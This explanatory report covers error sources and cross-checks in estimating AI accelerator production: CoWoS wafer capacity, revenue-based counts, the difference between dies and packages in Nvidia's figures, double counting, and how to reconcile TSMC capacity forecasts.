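# Error sources and cross-checks in AI accelerator production estimates

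## How AI accelerators are made and the two ways of counting them

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia is the largest seller. AMD sells a competing line, and Google and Amazon design their own for their data centers. None of these companies publishes a full production count, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that packages nearly all the leading designs, does not disclose its packaging capacity. Analysts therefore infer production from other evidence, and their results often differ.

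The number of accelerators produced matters to governments as well as investors. Recent US policy on exports of Nvidia's H200 accelerator to China requires a showing that the exports will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers, according to the *AI chip components documentation* from Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes data on the AI industry. That showing requires at least a rough estimate of how many chips the supply chain can produce.

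Analysts count AI accelerators in two ways. A bottom-up estimate starts with physical inputs, usually the wafers that pass through TSMC's packaging lines, and calculates how many chips they yield. A revenue-based estimate divides the seller's revenue by a price. The two methods count the same chips at different points between factory and customer, so comparing them requires knowing the order of the steps.

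### From wafer to data center

Production begins with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across, on which TSMC prints many copies of a processor. Each copy, once cut out, is called a die. The share of dies that work is the yield, which Epoch AI puts at 50–85% for the most advanced manufacturing processes, with lower yields for larger dies. An accelerator may contain more than one die. Each unit of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which first shipped in late 2024, has two.

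The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. It consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The amount per accelerator has grown fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes that Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell model, carries 288 gigabytes, while the older H200 carries 141. Nvidia buys memory directly and can hold it as raw material before the processors are ready.

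TSMC then joins the processor and memory using Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, or CoWoS. It first makes a wafer of many interposers, which are thin layers of wiring. It bonds the dies and memory stacks side by side on each interposer, which is the "chip on wafer" part. After cutting up the wafer, TSMC or a partner mounts each piece on a substrate, the base that connects it to a circuit board. SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) Wiki* lists encapsulation, testing and the addition of cooling parts as the last steps in the sequence.

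At this step, "wafer" means a packaging wafer, which carries interposers, rather than a wafer of processors. The usual measure of CoWoS capacity, wafers per month, counts only packaging wafers.

CoWoS comes in several versions. CoWoS-S uses a single piece of silicon as its interposer, which can be up to about 2,700 square millimeters according to TSMC's *CoWoS®*. For larger packages, TSMC offers CoWoS-L, which has small silicon bridges inside a molded layer and has been in volume production since 2024. Nvidia moved to CoWoS-L with Blackwell.

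Outside assembly and test companies (OSATs) do some of the packaging. AnandTech's *TSMC* reports that in 2023 TSMC had certified two of them for final CoWoS assembly, and quotes a TSMC manager naming ASE and SPIL as partners. The interposer stage at TSMC was still the bottleneck, so the partners were finishing packages that TSMC had begun, not adding a second stream of chips.

The production line makes packages, each with processor dies and memory on one substrate. The package is the natural unit to count because buyers usually mean one package when they say "one accelerator" or "one GPU". If a package fails its tests, the manufacturer may rework it, which means repairing and retesting it, or scrap it, which destroys the good dies and memory inside. The chip designer lists unfinished units on its balance sheet as work in process and completed but unsold units as finished goods.

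A package still has to go onto a board, and often into a rack. Nvidia's *Proxy Statement for the 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble and test the company's final products. Nvidia typically delivers its data-center hardware as racks, subsystems or modules. A Blackwell NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators, 36 general-purpose processors and the equipment that links them.

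The finished accelerators are then sold, often to a company that won't use them itself. Some of Nvidia's direct customers are server makers, system integrators and distributors. A server maker builds the accelerators into machines and ships those to a data center, where the operator needs power, cooling and network connections before it can use the chips. The lag is the time between a production step and the sale of the finished chip. For packaging, Epoch AI assumes a lag of about eight weeks.

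Google buys its accelerators, called TPUs, from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC, as Epoch AI describes in its account of chip sales. Analysts can therefore observe the sale in Broadcom's accounts.

### What "production" can mean

A figure for accelerator "production" may refer to any of five quantities:

- packages completed in a period, whether or not anyone has bought them
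- chips in stock on a given date, which is a level and not a rate
- chips sold, meaning those for which the seller has recorded revenue
- chips delivered to the data centers that will use them
- chips running there, after installation and net of any that have failed or retired

Suppose a company completes 1,000,000 packages in a quarter and sells 850,000, so its inventory grows by 150,000. In the same quarter, server makers deliver 750,000 of its chips to data centers, and operators switch on 600,000. An analyst could report 600,000, 750,000, 850,000 or 1,000,000 as the quarter's output without making an arithmetic error. Over several years the gaps between these counts shrink relative to the total, but in a single quarter of fast growth they can be larger than any other error in the estimate.

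Outsiders misread stock more easily than any other quantity. Nvidia held roughly 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. Those chips had used up wafers, memory and packaging capacity, yet no revenue-based estimate for 2025 would include them. Companies report stock in dollars, valued at production cost. To convert that value into units, an analyst needs to divide it by a bill of materials, the estimated cost of the parts and production steps in one chip. Dividing by the selling price would give far too few units. A write-down lowers the recorded value of stock that the company may not be able to sell at cost, but it does not reduce the number of chips the company holds.

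### The two formulas

The bottom-up formula gives packages completed:

packages completed = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × yield

Fewer packages fit on a wafer when the interposer is larger. To use illustrative round numbers, 20,000 packaging wafers with 15 packages each and a 95% yield give 285,000 packages. Because the formula multiplies its terms, a 10% error in any one of them causes a 10% error in the count.

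The number of wafers is the term that causes the most trouble. It should count only the wafers processed for the chip in question, but analysts usually have a capacity figure, often for the end of a year. For example, Epoch AI takes a figure of 65,000 to 75,000 wafers per month for the end of 2025 from industry reports. To convert capacity into wafers processed for each chip, analysts have to estimate how full the lines were and how capacity was divided among designers and their products. A combined total is not enough, because the number of chips per wafer depends on package size.

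The revenue-based formula gives chips sold:

chips sold = accelerator revenue ÷ average selling price

Another Reuters report that Epoch AI uses says analysts estimated about 1 million units and over $12 billion of revenue in 2024 for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. That implies an average price of roughly $12,000. Most products are harder to isolate because Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown of revenue by chip. Epoch AI therefore divides each quarter's total between generations with the help of management's remarks on earnings calls, then applies prices from press reports and analysts.

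Revenue has one clear advantage over packaging capacity because the company reports it every quarter. Nvidia announced $107.6 billion of data-center revenue for the three months to October 25, 2026, but accelerators account for only part of such a total. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* put computing products at $51.3 billion and networking at $11.0 billion. Dividing the combined $62.3 billion by the price of an accelerator would make the count 21% too high. Even the computing line includes some software, cloud services and server parts. The accounts themselves are also slightly uncertain. US securities regulators are reportedly examining Nvidia's accounting, though Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* adds that the precise focus is unknown and the inquiry may end without charges.

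### Who produces the figures

TSMC has the best information but publishes little of it. Its quarterly reports break down wafer revenue by manufacturing process, which helps in estimating the number of processor wafers. It says that packaging capacity is expanding but doesn't give a number.

Market research firms such as Taiwan's TrendForce and trade publications such as DigiTimes and SemiWiki publish capacity figures. TrendForce also publishes each chip designer's share of the memory market. These figures are generally based on what suppliers, equipment makers and customers tell the researchers, and readers can seldom inspect the evidence. Two outlets may also publish the same number because they heard it from the same person.

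Sell-side banks, whose analysts write research for investors, often also estimate how many packaging wafers go to each named customer, as JPMorgan does. JPMorgan's method is not public, so when its estimates differ from another forecaster's, nobody outside the bank can tell which assumption is responsible. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, covers similar ground in more technical detail, but most of the useful numbers are available only to paying customers. Its *AI Expansion*, for instance, explained the technology for free but limited the details on capacity and suppliers to subscribers.

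Epoch AI differs in publishing its method, assumptions and data, so a reader can find the assumption that most affects a result and change it. It gives ranges as well as central values, which it calculates from 10,000 simulated draws across the uncertain inputs. Its inputs are not necessarily better than a bank's, and many come from the same analysts.

### Working back from revenue to wafers

Epoch AI's figures for packaging wafers look like a bottom-up estimate, and it would be easy to use them as one. For Nvidia and AMD they come from the opposite direction. Epoch AI begins with its revenue-based estimate of chips sold, moves each quarter's chips back to the time when they were in packaging, and adds chips that the company had made but not sold. It then runs the bottom-up formula in reverse:

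packaging wafers = chips made ÷ (packages per wafer × yield)

The result is the number of wafers that Nvidia must have used if its revenue, the assumed prices and the package sizes are right. An analyst who started from TSMC's capacity can compare this number directly with their own wafer estimate. Epoch AI lists this kind of cross-check among the purposes of the dataset.

Suppose the analyst has credited Nvidia with 500,000 packaging wafers in 2025. That is about a third more than Epoch AI's central estimate of about 377,000, which already includes unsold chips. The gap could arise because the packaging lines were partly idle or because more packages failed than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI's prices may also be too high, which would make its chip count too low, or the analyst's capacity figure may be wrong.

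Epoch AI's and JPMorgan's wafer estimates for 2024 are close for Nvidia but not for Google. For Nvidia, Epoch AI estimated 187,000 wafers and JPMorgan estimated 192,000, a gap of about 3%. For Google's chips, Epoch AI estimated 51,000 and JPMorgan estimated 70,000, or 37% more. Part of the Google gap may arise because JPMorgan lists the wafers under Broadcom, which also makes custom chips for other customers.

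The close match for Nvidia is good evidence, but weaker than it first seems, because errors can cancel. If Epoch AI's average price were 10% too high and its packages per wafer 10% too low, its chip count would be 9% too low, but its wafer count would still be within about 1% of the truth. The sources are also not fully independent, since SemiAnalysis supplies some of the prices behind Epoch AI's chip counts. Epoch AI's percentages of total CoWoS capacity are a weaker test than its wafer counts, because the total comes from the same industry reports that a bottom-up analyst would use. Epoch AI is also more confident in its annual figures than in its quarterly ones, which shift with the assumed lag and the treatment of year-end stock.

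### Common errors and their direction

Most mistakes in a bottom-up estimate make the count too high, because the usual mistake is to overlook something that keeps output below capacity. Revenue-based estimates can be too high or too low.

| Error | Estimate affected | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Counting dies as packages | Either | Too high; double for Blackwell |
| Using year-end capacity as the year's average | Bottom-up | Too high while capacity is growing |
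| Assuming full lines, or accelerators on every wafer | Bottom-up | Too high |
| Adding an OSAT's finishing work to TSMC's output | Bottom-up | Too high |
| Treating the packaging date as the sale date | Bottom-up, as a measure of sales | Too high while output is growing |
| Leaving out yield, or counting rework as new units | Bottom-up | Too high |
| Treating chips sold as chips made | Revenue-based | Too low while stock is building up |
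| Dividing all data-center revenue by a chip price | Revenue-based | Too high |
| Setting the average selling price too high | Revenue-based | Too low |
| Assuming that all HBM sold went straight into accelerators | Bottom-up, from memory | Too high while buyers are stockpiling |

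## Counting each accelerator once

Both formulas give the number of packages, but analysts often compare the result with figures in another unit. Nvidia has used "GPU" for both a die and a package, sometimes in the same presentation. Several companies also handle each package on its way to a data center, and more than one may include it in its figures. Either problem can double an estimate, so it helps to settle the unit before looking at capacity or prices.

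### The units in a Blackwell rack

Besides its two processor dies, each Blackwell package holds eight stacks of HBM. To make a GB200 module, Nvidia mounts two packages on a board with one Grace CPU, a general-purpose processor. Nvidia calls this module a superchip. A GB200 NVL72 rack contains 36 of them, so the same hardware produces several counts:

| Unit | In one NVL72 rack | In 3 million packages |
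|---|---|---|
| GB200 modules | 36 | 1.5 million, if all go into modules |
| Packages | 72 | 3 million |
| Processor dies | 144 | 6 million |
| HBM stacks | 576 | 24 million |

The number of memory stacks is a useful check on the other counts. In conference slides from March 2025, Nvidia (2025) listed 72 GPUs and 576 memory chips for a Blackwell rack. Each package has eight stacks, so 576 stacks correspond to 72 packages, and "GPU" on that slide meant a package.

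The same arithmetic works for a packaging wafer. A video that Nvidia played at its October 2025 conference, transcribed in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), described 32 Blackwell dies and 128 memory stacks going onto one interposer wafer. Either count works out to 16 packages. An analyst who entered 32 packages per wafer would get 320,000 accelerators from 10,000 wafers, before yield losses, instead of 160,000.

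### Six million shipped and twenty million forecast

At the October conference, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had already shipped 6 million Blackwells. He said that Hopper, the previous generation, had sold 4 million GPUs in its whole life, while Blackwell and the early part of its successor, Rubin, would reach 20 million by the end of 2026. During this comparison, he mentioned that each Blackwell has two GPUs in one large package.

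The 6 million are therefore dies, which means Nvidia had shipped 3 million packages. Epoch AI interprets the statement the same way. Three million is the number to compare with a revenue-based estimate. The forecast of 20 million dies is equivalent to 10 million packages. Hopper has one die per package, so its 4 million needs no conversion.

Prices support this reading. Huang put the revenue from Blackwell and early Rubin products at $500 billion through 2026. Dividing by 20 million gives $25,000 each, but Epoch AI notes that Huang had earlier priced a standalone B200 package at $30,000 to $40,000. Dividing by 10 million gives $50,000, close to the $44,000 to $49,000 per package that SemiAnalysis estimated for complete GB200 racks. The comparison is rough, since the total includes Rubin and Nvidia doesn't sell everything as full racks, but an average package price of $25,000 is hard to believe.

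Huang left China out of these figures, so a worldwide count has to add the chips sold there. The 20 million also appears to be cumulative. If it includes the 6 million already shipped, 14 million dies remained to be shipped, or 7 million packages. Huang was inconsistent on this point, first calling the $500 billion cumulative and then describing it as business for the next five quarters. According to the summary printed above the transcript, Nvidia expects to ship 6 million units in Blackwell's first five quarters of production. This is wrong, because Huang said the company had already shipped them in about four.

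### The 3.6 million of March 2025

An earlier figure from Huang needs more than a unit conversion. One of the March 2025 slides compared 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024 with 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs "so far" in 2025, with a note giving two GPUs per chip. *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (Jander, 2025) correctly converted the Blackwell figure at the time to 1.8 million packages containing 3.6 million dies.

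However, most of those packages had been ordered but not shipped. Huang told financial analysts the next day that the four largest cloud providers had ordered them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO says orders for 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs exclude Meta* (2025). The figure also left out Meta, smaller cloud companies and startups, so it was not a market total.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, had noticed that the number looked high. In *NVIDIA at GTC Financial Analyst Q&A* (2025), Rasgon halved the 3.6 million and valued the 1.8 million chips at about $50 billion to $70 billion. Epoch AI puts Blackwell revenue at $11 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2025. Nvidia would have needed to sell roughly $40 billion more in seven weeks to have shipped all 1.8 million by the keynote, whereas its computing products had brought in $102.3 billion in the entire previous fiscal year.

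Zuhair (2025), in *NVIDIA Has Sold Over Three Million Blackwell AI GPUs This Year*, counted dies as finished units and orders as shipments. The article concluded that Blackwell had almost tripled Hopper's sales, and the ratio of 3.6 million to 1.3 million suggests this. Counted in packages, the figures are 1.8 million and 1.3 million, a gain of 38% rather than 177%. The 38% figure still compares part of a year's orders for Blackwell with a full year's shipments of Hopper.

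The October figures led to a similar comparison. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) relayed a forecast of 20 million units for the new generation, up from 4 million for Hopper. The number of packages grows only 2.5 times, although the number of units grows fivefold.

Dies are still the right unit for estimating processor wafers, because TSMC has to print every one. A Blackwell package also has about twice as many transistors as an H200, so the fivefold figure is a fair rough measure of growth in processor silicon. It is a poor guide to the number of racks. It is also a poor guide to packaging demand, because two Blackwell dies share one interposer.

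Counting dies as packages doubles the estimates of both racks and power. Forrester's *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (2025) quotes the 3.6 million GPUs beside the power needs of a single NVL72 rack, without converting that count of dies to packages. A reader who divided 3.6 million by 72 would get 50,000 racks. In Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, Huang says a rack uses 120 kilowatts, so 50,000 racks would need 6 gigawatts. The 1.8 million packages would fill only 25,000 racks and need 3 gigawatts.

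Converting twice is an equally easy mistake. Jander's 1.8 million is already a count of packages, and halving it again would undercount accelerators by 900,000.

### From NVL72 to NVL144 and back

In the same March keynote, Huang changed how Nvidia names its racks. He said Nvidia had been wrong to call Blackwell's two-die chip one GPU, and that from then on each die would count as a GPU. The next rack would therefore be called the Vera Rubin NVL144. He chose not to rename the Blackwell racks, so Nvidia was selling a rack named for its 72 packages while presenting its Blackwell orders in dies.

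In SemiAnalysis's *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) called the change the third rule of "Jensen math". Under the other two, Nvidia quotes computing speeds that depend on a shortcut almost nobody uses, and counts a link's bandwidth as the sum of what it can send and receive. Each rule doubles a headline number without any change to the hardware. The NVL144, for example, was to hold 72 packages with two compute dies each, in the same type of rack as the GB200 NVL72.

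The new names also made future racks harder to compare. Nvidia planned a Rubin Ultra NVL576 with four compute dies per package. The number in the name would quadruple between the NVL144 and the NVL576, while the number of packages would only double, from 72 to 144. If AMD also counted each compute die as a GPU, a server with eight MI300X accelerators would be a 64-GPU system, because each MI300X package has eight compute dies.

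Huang was still counting this way in October 2025, when he described a Rubin computing tray as four packages or eight GPUs. According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), Nvidia returned to the name NVL72 in late December 2025. Nvidia confirmed the name at the CES trade show in January 2026, before customers could buy the rack.

Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, said in a briefing covered by CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) that Nvidia made the change to be consistent with how it had described Blackwell. That is a reasonable motive, but it doesn't explain why the company had abandoned the old count nine months earlier.

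Nvidia's specifications for the Vera Rubin NVL72 list 72 Rubin GPUs, so for these racks "GPU" again means a package. Huang's 2025 totals still count dies. The rack's name doesn't show which unit Nvidia will use in its next shipment total, so each new total needs to be checked against the wording, the price or the number of racks.

Modules are another possible unit of count. Nvidia (2026) announced in January that Microsoft's new data centers would scale to hundreds of thousands of Vera Rubin superchips. Each superchip has two packages, so 200,000 superchips would have 400,000 accelerators containing 800,000 compute dies.

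### Other accelerators with several dies

Amazon's Trainium2, Google's seventh-generation TPU and Huawei's Ascend 910C all have two compute dies per package. Their makers generally treat the whole package as the chip, so Amazon's February 2026 disclosure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips therefore needs no halving. Anyone who counts Google's chips from software can count each one twice, because each compute die appears to a program as a separate device.

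Huawei's output shows why analysts have to convert dies to packages separately for each product. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 200,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 600,000 of the 910C in 2025. The 910B has one compute die and the 910C has two, so these 800,000 packages contain 1.4 million compute dies. An analyst who halved the die total would get 700,000 packages and undercount the 910B by 100,000.

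A single generation can also mix package types. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to make a one-die version of the B300 for smaller servers, with 16 packages on each board. Halving the number of dies would undercount accelerators of this type.

Many packages also contain smaller dies that handle connections, and these don't belong in a count of compute dies. Rubin has two of them beside its two main processors. AMD's MI300A combines accelerator and CPU dies in one package, but it still counts as one accelerator.

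### One package, two companies

An analyst who counts in packages throughout can still count some of them twice. At the factory, this can happen if the analyst adds TSMC's chip-on-wafer capacity to an OSAT's capacity for the later on-substrate stage.

Suppose TSMC can process 60,000 wafers per month at the chip-on-wafer stage, and an OSAT can mount the pieces from 20,000 wafers. Adding the two gives 80,000, which is a third too high, because the OSAT is working on wafers that TSMC has already processed. The rule is to add capacities only within a stage and then take the smaller total:

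maximum output = the smaller of total chip-on-wafer capacity and total on-substrate capacity

If TSMC can mount the pieces from another 45,000 wafers itself, total on-substrate capacity is 65,000 wafers, but the chip-on-wafer stage still limits output to 60,000. If an OSAT opened its own chip-on-wafer line with a capacity of 5,000 wafers, the limit would rise to 65,000. An analyst can therefore use a published OSAT capacity figure only if they know which stage it describes.

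Custom chips create a similar problem further along the chain, because one forecaster may list the wafers for TPUs under Google and another under Broadcom. A table that included both Epoch AI's 51,000 wafers for Google in 2024 and JPMorgan's 70,000 for Broadcom would total 121,000, although Broadcom's figure already includes most of Google's wafers.

Each package should appear under only one company. An analyst who accepts both estimates and wants to list Google separately should subtract Google's 51,000 from Broadcom's 70,000, which leaves 19,000 for Broadcom's other customers. That remainder is unreliable because it also includes any difference between Epoch AI's and JPMorgan's estimates.

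Epoch AI calculates that Broadcom earned $8 billion to $8.5 billion from custom accelerators in its 2024 fiscal year, including $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google. Adding Google's spending on these chips to Broadcom's accelerator revenue would count the same sales twice and nearly double the total.

Data center counts can lead to the same mistake. Epoch AI estimates that two sites Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic had about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Those chips are among the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed. Listing Amazon and Anthropic separately would count them twice, giving a total of about 2.4 million.

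### CPUs and network chips

Some of the packages and revenue in these figures are not for accelerators. Broadcom's AI chip revenue for fiscal 2024 was $12.2 billion, but management's remarks imply that 30–35% of its AI chip revenue comes from networking products. As with Nvidia's revenue, the analyst has to subtract the networking part before dividing by a price.

Packaging capacity needs the same care because CPUs and network chips increasingly combine several dies. Chu and colleagues describe Nvidia's Vera CPU as one large compute die with separate dies for memory control and connections. Nvidia's Spectrum-6 network switch has eight connection dies around a central one. A multi-die design is a reason to check whether a chip uses CoWoS, but not proof that it does. The same applies to AMD's CPUs.

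Analysts should subtract the wafers used for other products before multiplying by accelerators per wafer. Suppose a designer uses 10,000 packaging wafers in a quarter, of which 1,000 carry CPUs at 30 per wafer. With 16 accelerators on each of the other 9,000 wafers, the designer gets 144,000 accelerators before yield losses. Treating all 10,000 as accelerator wafers gives 160,000, which is 11% too many. Counting every package as an accelerator, including the CPUs, gives 174,000, which is 21% too many.

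## Choosing a CoWoS capacity figure

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, so a bottom-up estimate has to start from an outside figure. Forecasts for the end of 2026 range from 90,000 to 140,000 wafers per month. Much of the spread has ordinary causes, such as when a forecast was made or whether it includes other companies' lines. An analyst who finds the cause can often reconcile two figures without deciding which forecaster to trust.

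### What TSMC discloses

On quarterly earnings calls, TSMC's executives discuss packaging shortages and spending but don't give capacity in wafers. In October 2025 an analyst asked about the CoWoS plan for 2026. According to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*, management declined to give numbers and said only that capacity for both chipmaking and packaging was very tight.

The shortage had not eased by the following summer. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He also welcomed competition from EMIB-T, Intel's rival packaging method, because customers who package elsewhere can still buy their processor wafers from TSMC. A company with idle packaging lines would be unlikely to welcome a competitor, so the remark is good evidence that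 TSMC's lines were nearly full in mid-2026, but it doesn't indicate how many wafers they were processing.

TSMC's spending plans are also hard to convert into wafers. On the same call, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, with 10% to 20%, or $6 billion to $12.8 billion, for "advanced packaging, testing, mask making and others". When an analyst asked for the packaging figure alone, Wei answered that TSMC moves money to whichever tools are the bottleneck, and that testers had become one. Spending in this category could therefore rise without adding any CoWoS capacity.

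In October 2026 TSMC kept the budget unchanged. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the call, reports that it also planned 13 plants in Taiwan for leading-edge chips and packaging, and five or six abroad. The total doesn't separate packaging plants from chip plants. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large and that it was impossible to tell whether it would widen or narrow. He was referring to wafers in general. Neither account of the call includes a monthly CoWoS figure.

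The closest thing to an official CoWoS capacity figure is TSMC's May 2026 forecast that capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. Five years of 80% growth multiplies capacity by about 19, but TSMC did not publish the starting level. A 2022 capacity of 8,000 wafers per month would lead to about 150,000 in 2027, and 12,000 would lead to about 227,000. The growth rate is therefore compatible with many forecasts and can't be used to choose between them.

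A small wording error can also ruin a capacity figure. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026) relayed a newspaper report that advanced packaging capacity would grow by about 80% from 2022 to 2027, which reads as total growth over the whole period. If CoWoS capacity grew by that much from 12,000 wafers per month, it would be below 22,000 in 2027. TSMC had already passed that level by the end of 2024.

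### TrendForce and TrendForce News

Some widely quoted capacity figures carry TrendForce's name but did not come from its researchers. The firm also runs a news service, TrendForce News, which says it operates independently of the research team. Its articles often summarize Taiwanese newspapers, which quote investors or suppliers without naming them.

*TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (TrendForce, 2024) reports a forecast of 90,000 wafers per month for the end of 2026. TrendForce's news service took the figure from Commercial Times, a Taiwanese newspaper that was citing institutional investors. Anyone who attributes the forecast to TrendForce gives it the authority of a research firm that did not make it, and may also count it twice, once under each name.

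A single article can contain both kinds of information. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (June 2026) relayed a forecast of capacity in wafers per month from the newspaper Economic Daily News. It then gave TrendForce's own view of the worldwide supply of 2.5D packaging, the broader family of side-by-side methods that includes CoWoS. TrendForce expected the severe shortage to begin easing by 2027, partly because TSMC planned to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60%.

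TrendForce's research also appears in press releases. I-Connect007, an electronics trade site, lists one from September 2026 about CoWoS-L remaining the mainstream package for AI chips through 2028. The quickest way to check whether a figure labeled "TrendForce" came from another outlet is to look for that outlet's name in the sentence containing the number. Published datasets can also depend on this distinction. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists SemiWiki and TrendForce as its sources for capacity at the end of 2025, so whether that figure is independent depends on which part of TrendForce supplied it.

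### Forecasts for the end of 2026

The table lists forecasts of TSMC's capacity by date. The July 2026 figure comes from DigiTimes, as reported by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 in *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). The September figure comes from the Taiwanese site TechNews, as summarized in *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) by AsiaAI.FYI, a newsletter that drafts its summaries with AI.

| Date of forecast | Origin | Wafers per month at the end of 2026 |
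|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Commercial Times, citing institutional investors | 90,000 |
| September 2025 | JPMorgan | 95,000 |
| November 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 120,000–130,000, raised from 100,000 |
| December 2025 | Equipment suppliers | 127,000 |
| June 2026 | Economic Daily News, citing institutional investors | 120,000–140,000, plus 50,000–60,000 at OSATs |
| July 2026 | DigiTimes, citing equipment makers | More than 130,000, up from an original plan of 110,000 |
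| September 2026 | TechNews | 130,000 |

The date of the forecast explains most of the range. Morgan Stanley's figure is 26% to 37% higher than JPMorgan's 95,000, but it was published two months later, and in that time Morgan Stanley revised its view of how fast TSMC would expand. Its previous forecast was 100,000, only 5% above JPMorgan's. The gap between the published figures is therefore little evidence of which bank has the better method.

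Averaging the table would be a mistake because the older forecasts pull the average down, even though newer information has replaced them. The average of the seven forecasts, using the midpoint of each range, is about 118,000, which is lower than every forecast since November 2025.

Later forecasts also require less guesswork. Equipment makers told DigiTimes that a packaging tool takes at least seven to nine months from order to shipment. For a tool to ship by the end of December 2026, TSMC had to order it by about late May. A forecaster in July 2026 could therefore ask suppliers about existing orders, whereas JPMorgan in September 2025 was predicting many decisions that TSMC had yet to make. Late deliveries or slow installation can still reduce the final figure.

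Old forecasts are not always too low. The same Commercial Times report's one-year forecast put capacity at 70,000 for the end of 2025, and in July 2026 DigiTimes gave the same figure for that year. The report's two-year forecast was about 30% below the latest estimates.

Another error is to count repeated reports as independent estimates. The last two rows both give roughly 130,000, but the reports may rest on the same suppliers' remarks. The DigiTimes figure also appeared on a Chinese site that credited both DigiTimes and a news agency, so a careless search could count one estimate three times. Agreement is more convincing when the estimates rest on different evidence, such as tool orders and customers' revenue.

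Floor space can also be a misleading measure of CoWoS capacity. Commercial Times reported in 2024 that AP8, a plant TSMC had bought in Tainan, was large enough for 40,000 to 50,000 wafers per month. The newspaper expected TSMC to use the building for both CoWoS and other packaging technologies, and to begin only small-scale production by the end of 2025. An analyst who added 45,000 wafers per month to the CoWoS total on the day the plant opened would have counted space that was meant for other products or had no tools yet.

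### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

In July 2026, DigiTimes cited "market chatter" that TSMC's CoWoS capacity would reach at least 200,000 wafers per month in 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). Suppliers thought this target was somewhat low, and optimists expected 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027. TSMC had not yet divided the equipment orders among its suppliers, so much of this capacity was still only planned.

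Two months later, TechNews gave 260,000 "by 2028". That could mean by the end of 2027, which would repeat the optimists' figure, or sometime during 2028, which would mean a slower expansion. Starting from 130,000 at the end of 2026, TSMC would have to double its capacity in one year to reach 260,000 by the end of 2027, but would need to grow by only 41% a year to reach it by the end of 2028.

TrendForce forecasts growth of more than 60%. If capacity is 130,000 at the end of 2026, that implies at least 208,000 a year later, close to the lower DigiTimes target. All of these forecasts indicate that TSMC intends to expand quickly, but they are too uncertain to support a 2027 accelerator count without a wide range.

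### TSMC or the whole industry

The Economic Daily News forecast for 2026 puts TSMC's own lines at 120,000 to 140,000 wafers per month and OSATs at another 50,000 to 60,000, for an industry total approaching 200,000. DigiTimes gave the same round number for TSMC alone in 2027. Anyone who remembers only "200,000 CoWoS wafers" could put the figure a year too early or attribute other companies' capacity to TSMC.

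The difference matters even if the analyst only wants one customer's wafers, because the customer's share and the capacity total have to cover the same factories. If a chip designer has half of TSMC's 130,000 wafers per month, it gets 65,000. Applying that share to an industry total of 185,000 would give 92,500, which is 42% too high.

Adding the OSATs' wafers is correct only if the OSATs carry out the same packaging stage as TSMC on separate wafers. The newspaper's report, as relayed, doesn't specify the stage. It also describes the OSATs' wafers as "new capacity", which might exclude existing lines. For a count that starts from TSMC's lines, it is safer to leave out the extra 50,000 to 60,000 wafers and consider adding them once their stage is known.

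### From a year-end rate to a year's wafers

Most forecasts give the monthly rate at the end of a year. Multiplying that rate by 12 overstates the year's output when capacity is growing, because it assumes TSMC had its December capacity from the start of January.

If capacity grows at a steady pace, the year's total is:

wafers in the year = 12 × (capacity at the start + capacity at the end) ÷ 2

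Epoch AI's ranges for CoWoS capacity in 2025 have midpoints of 37,500 wafers per month at the start of the year and 70,000 at the end. Their average is 53,750, which gives 645,000 wafers for the year. Using the year-end rate for all 12 months gives 840,000, which is 30% more. At 16 packages per wafer, the extra 195,000 wafers would overstate production by about 3.1 million accelerators.

The size of this error depends only on how much capacity grew:

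overstatement = (end − start) ÷ (end + start)

Multiplying year-end monthly capacity by 12 overstates the year's total by 33% if capacity doubles linearly during the year, and by nothing if capacity is flat. For 2026, linear growth from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers per month gives 1.2 million wafers, while 130,000 × 12 gives 1.56 million, which is 30% more.

Averaging over the year also narrows the disagreements between forecasters. A forecast of 130,000 for the end of 2026 is 44% higher than one of 90,000, but both begin the year at about 70,000, so the annual totals are 1.2 million and 960,000, a difference of 25%.

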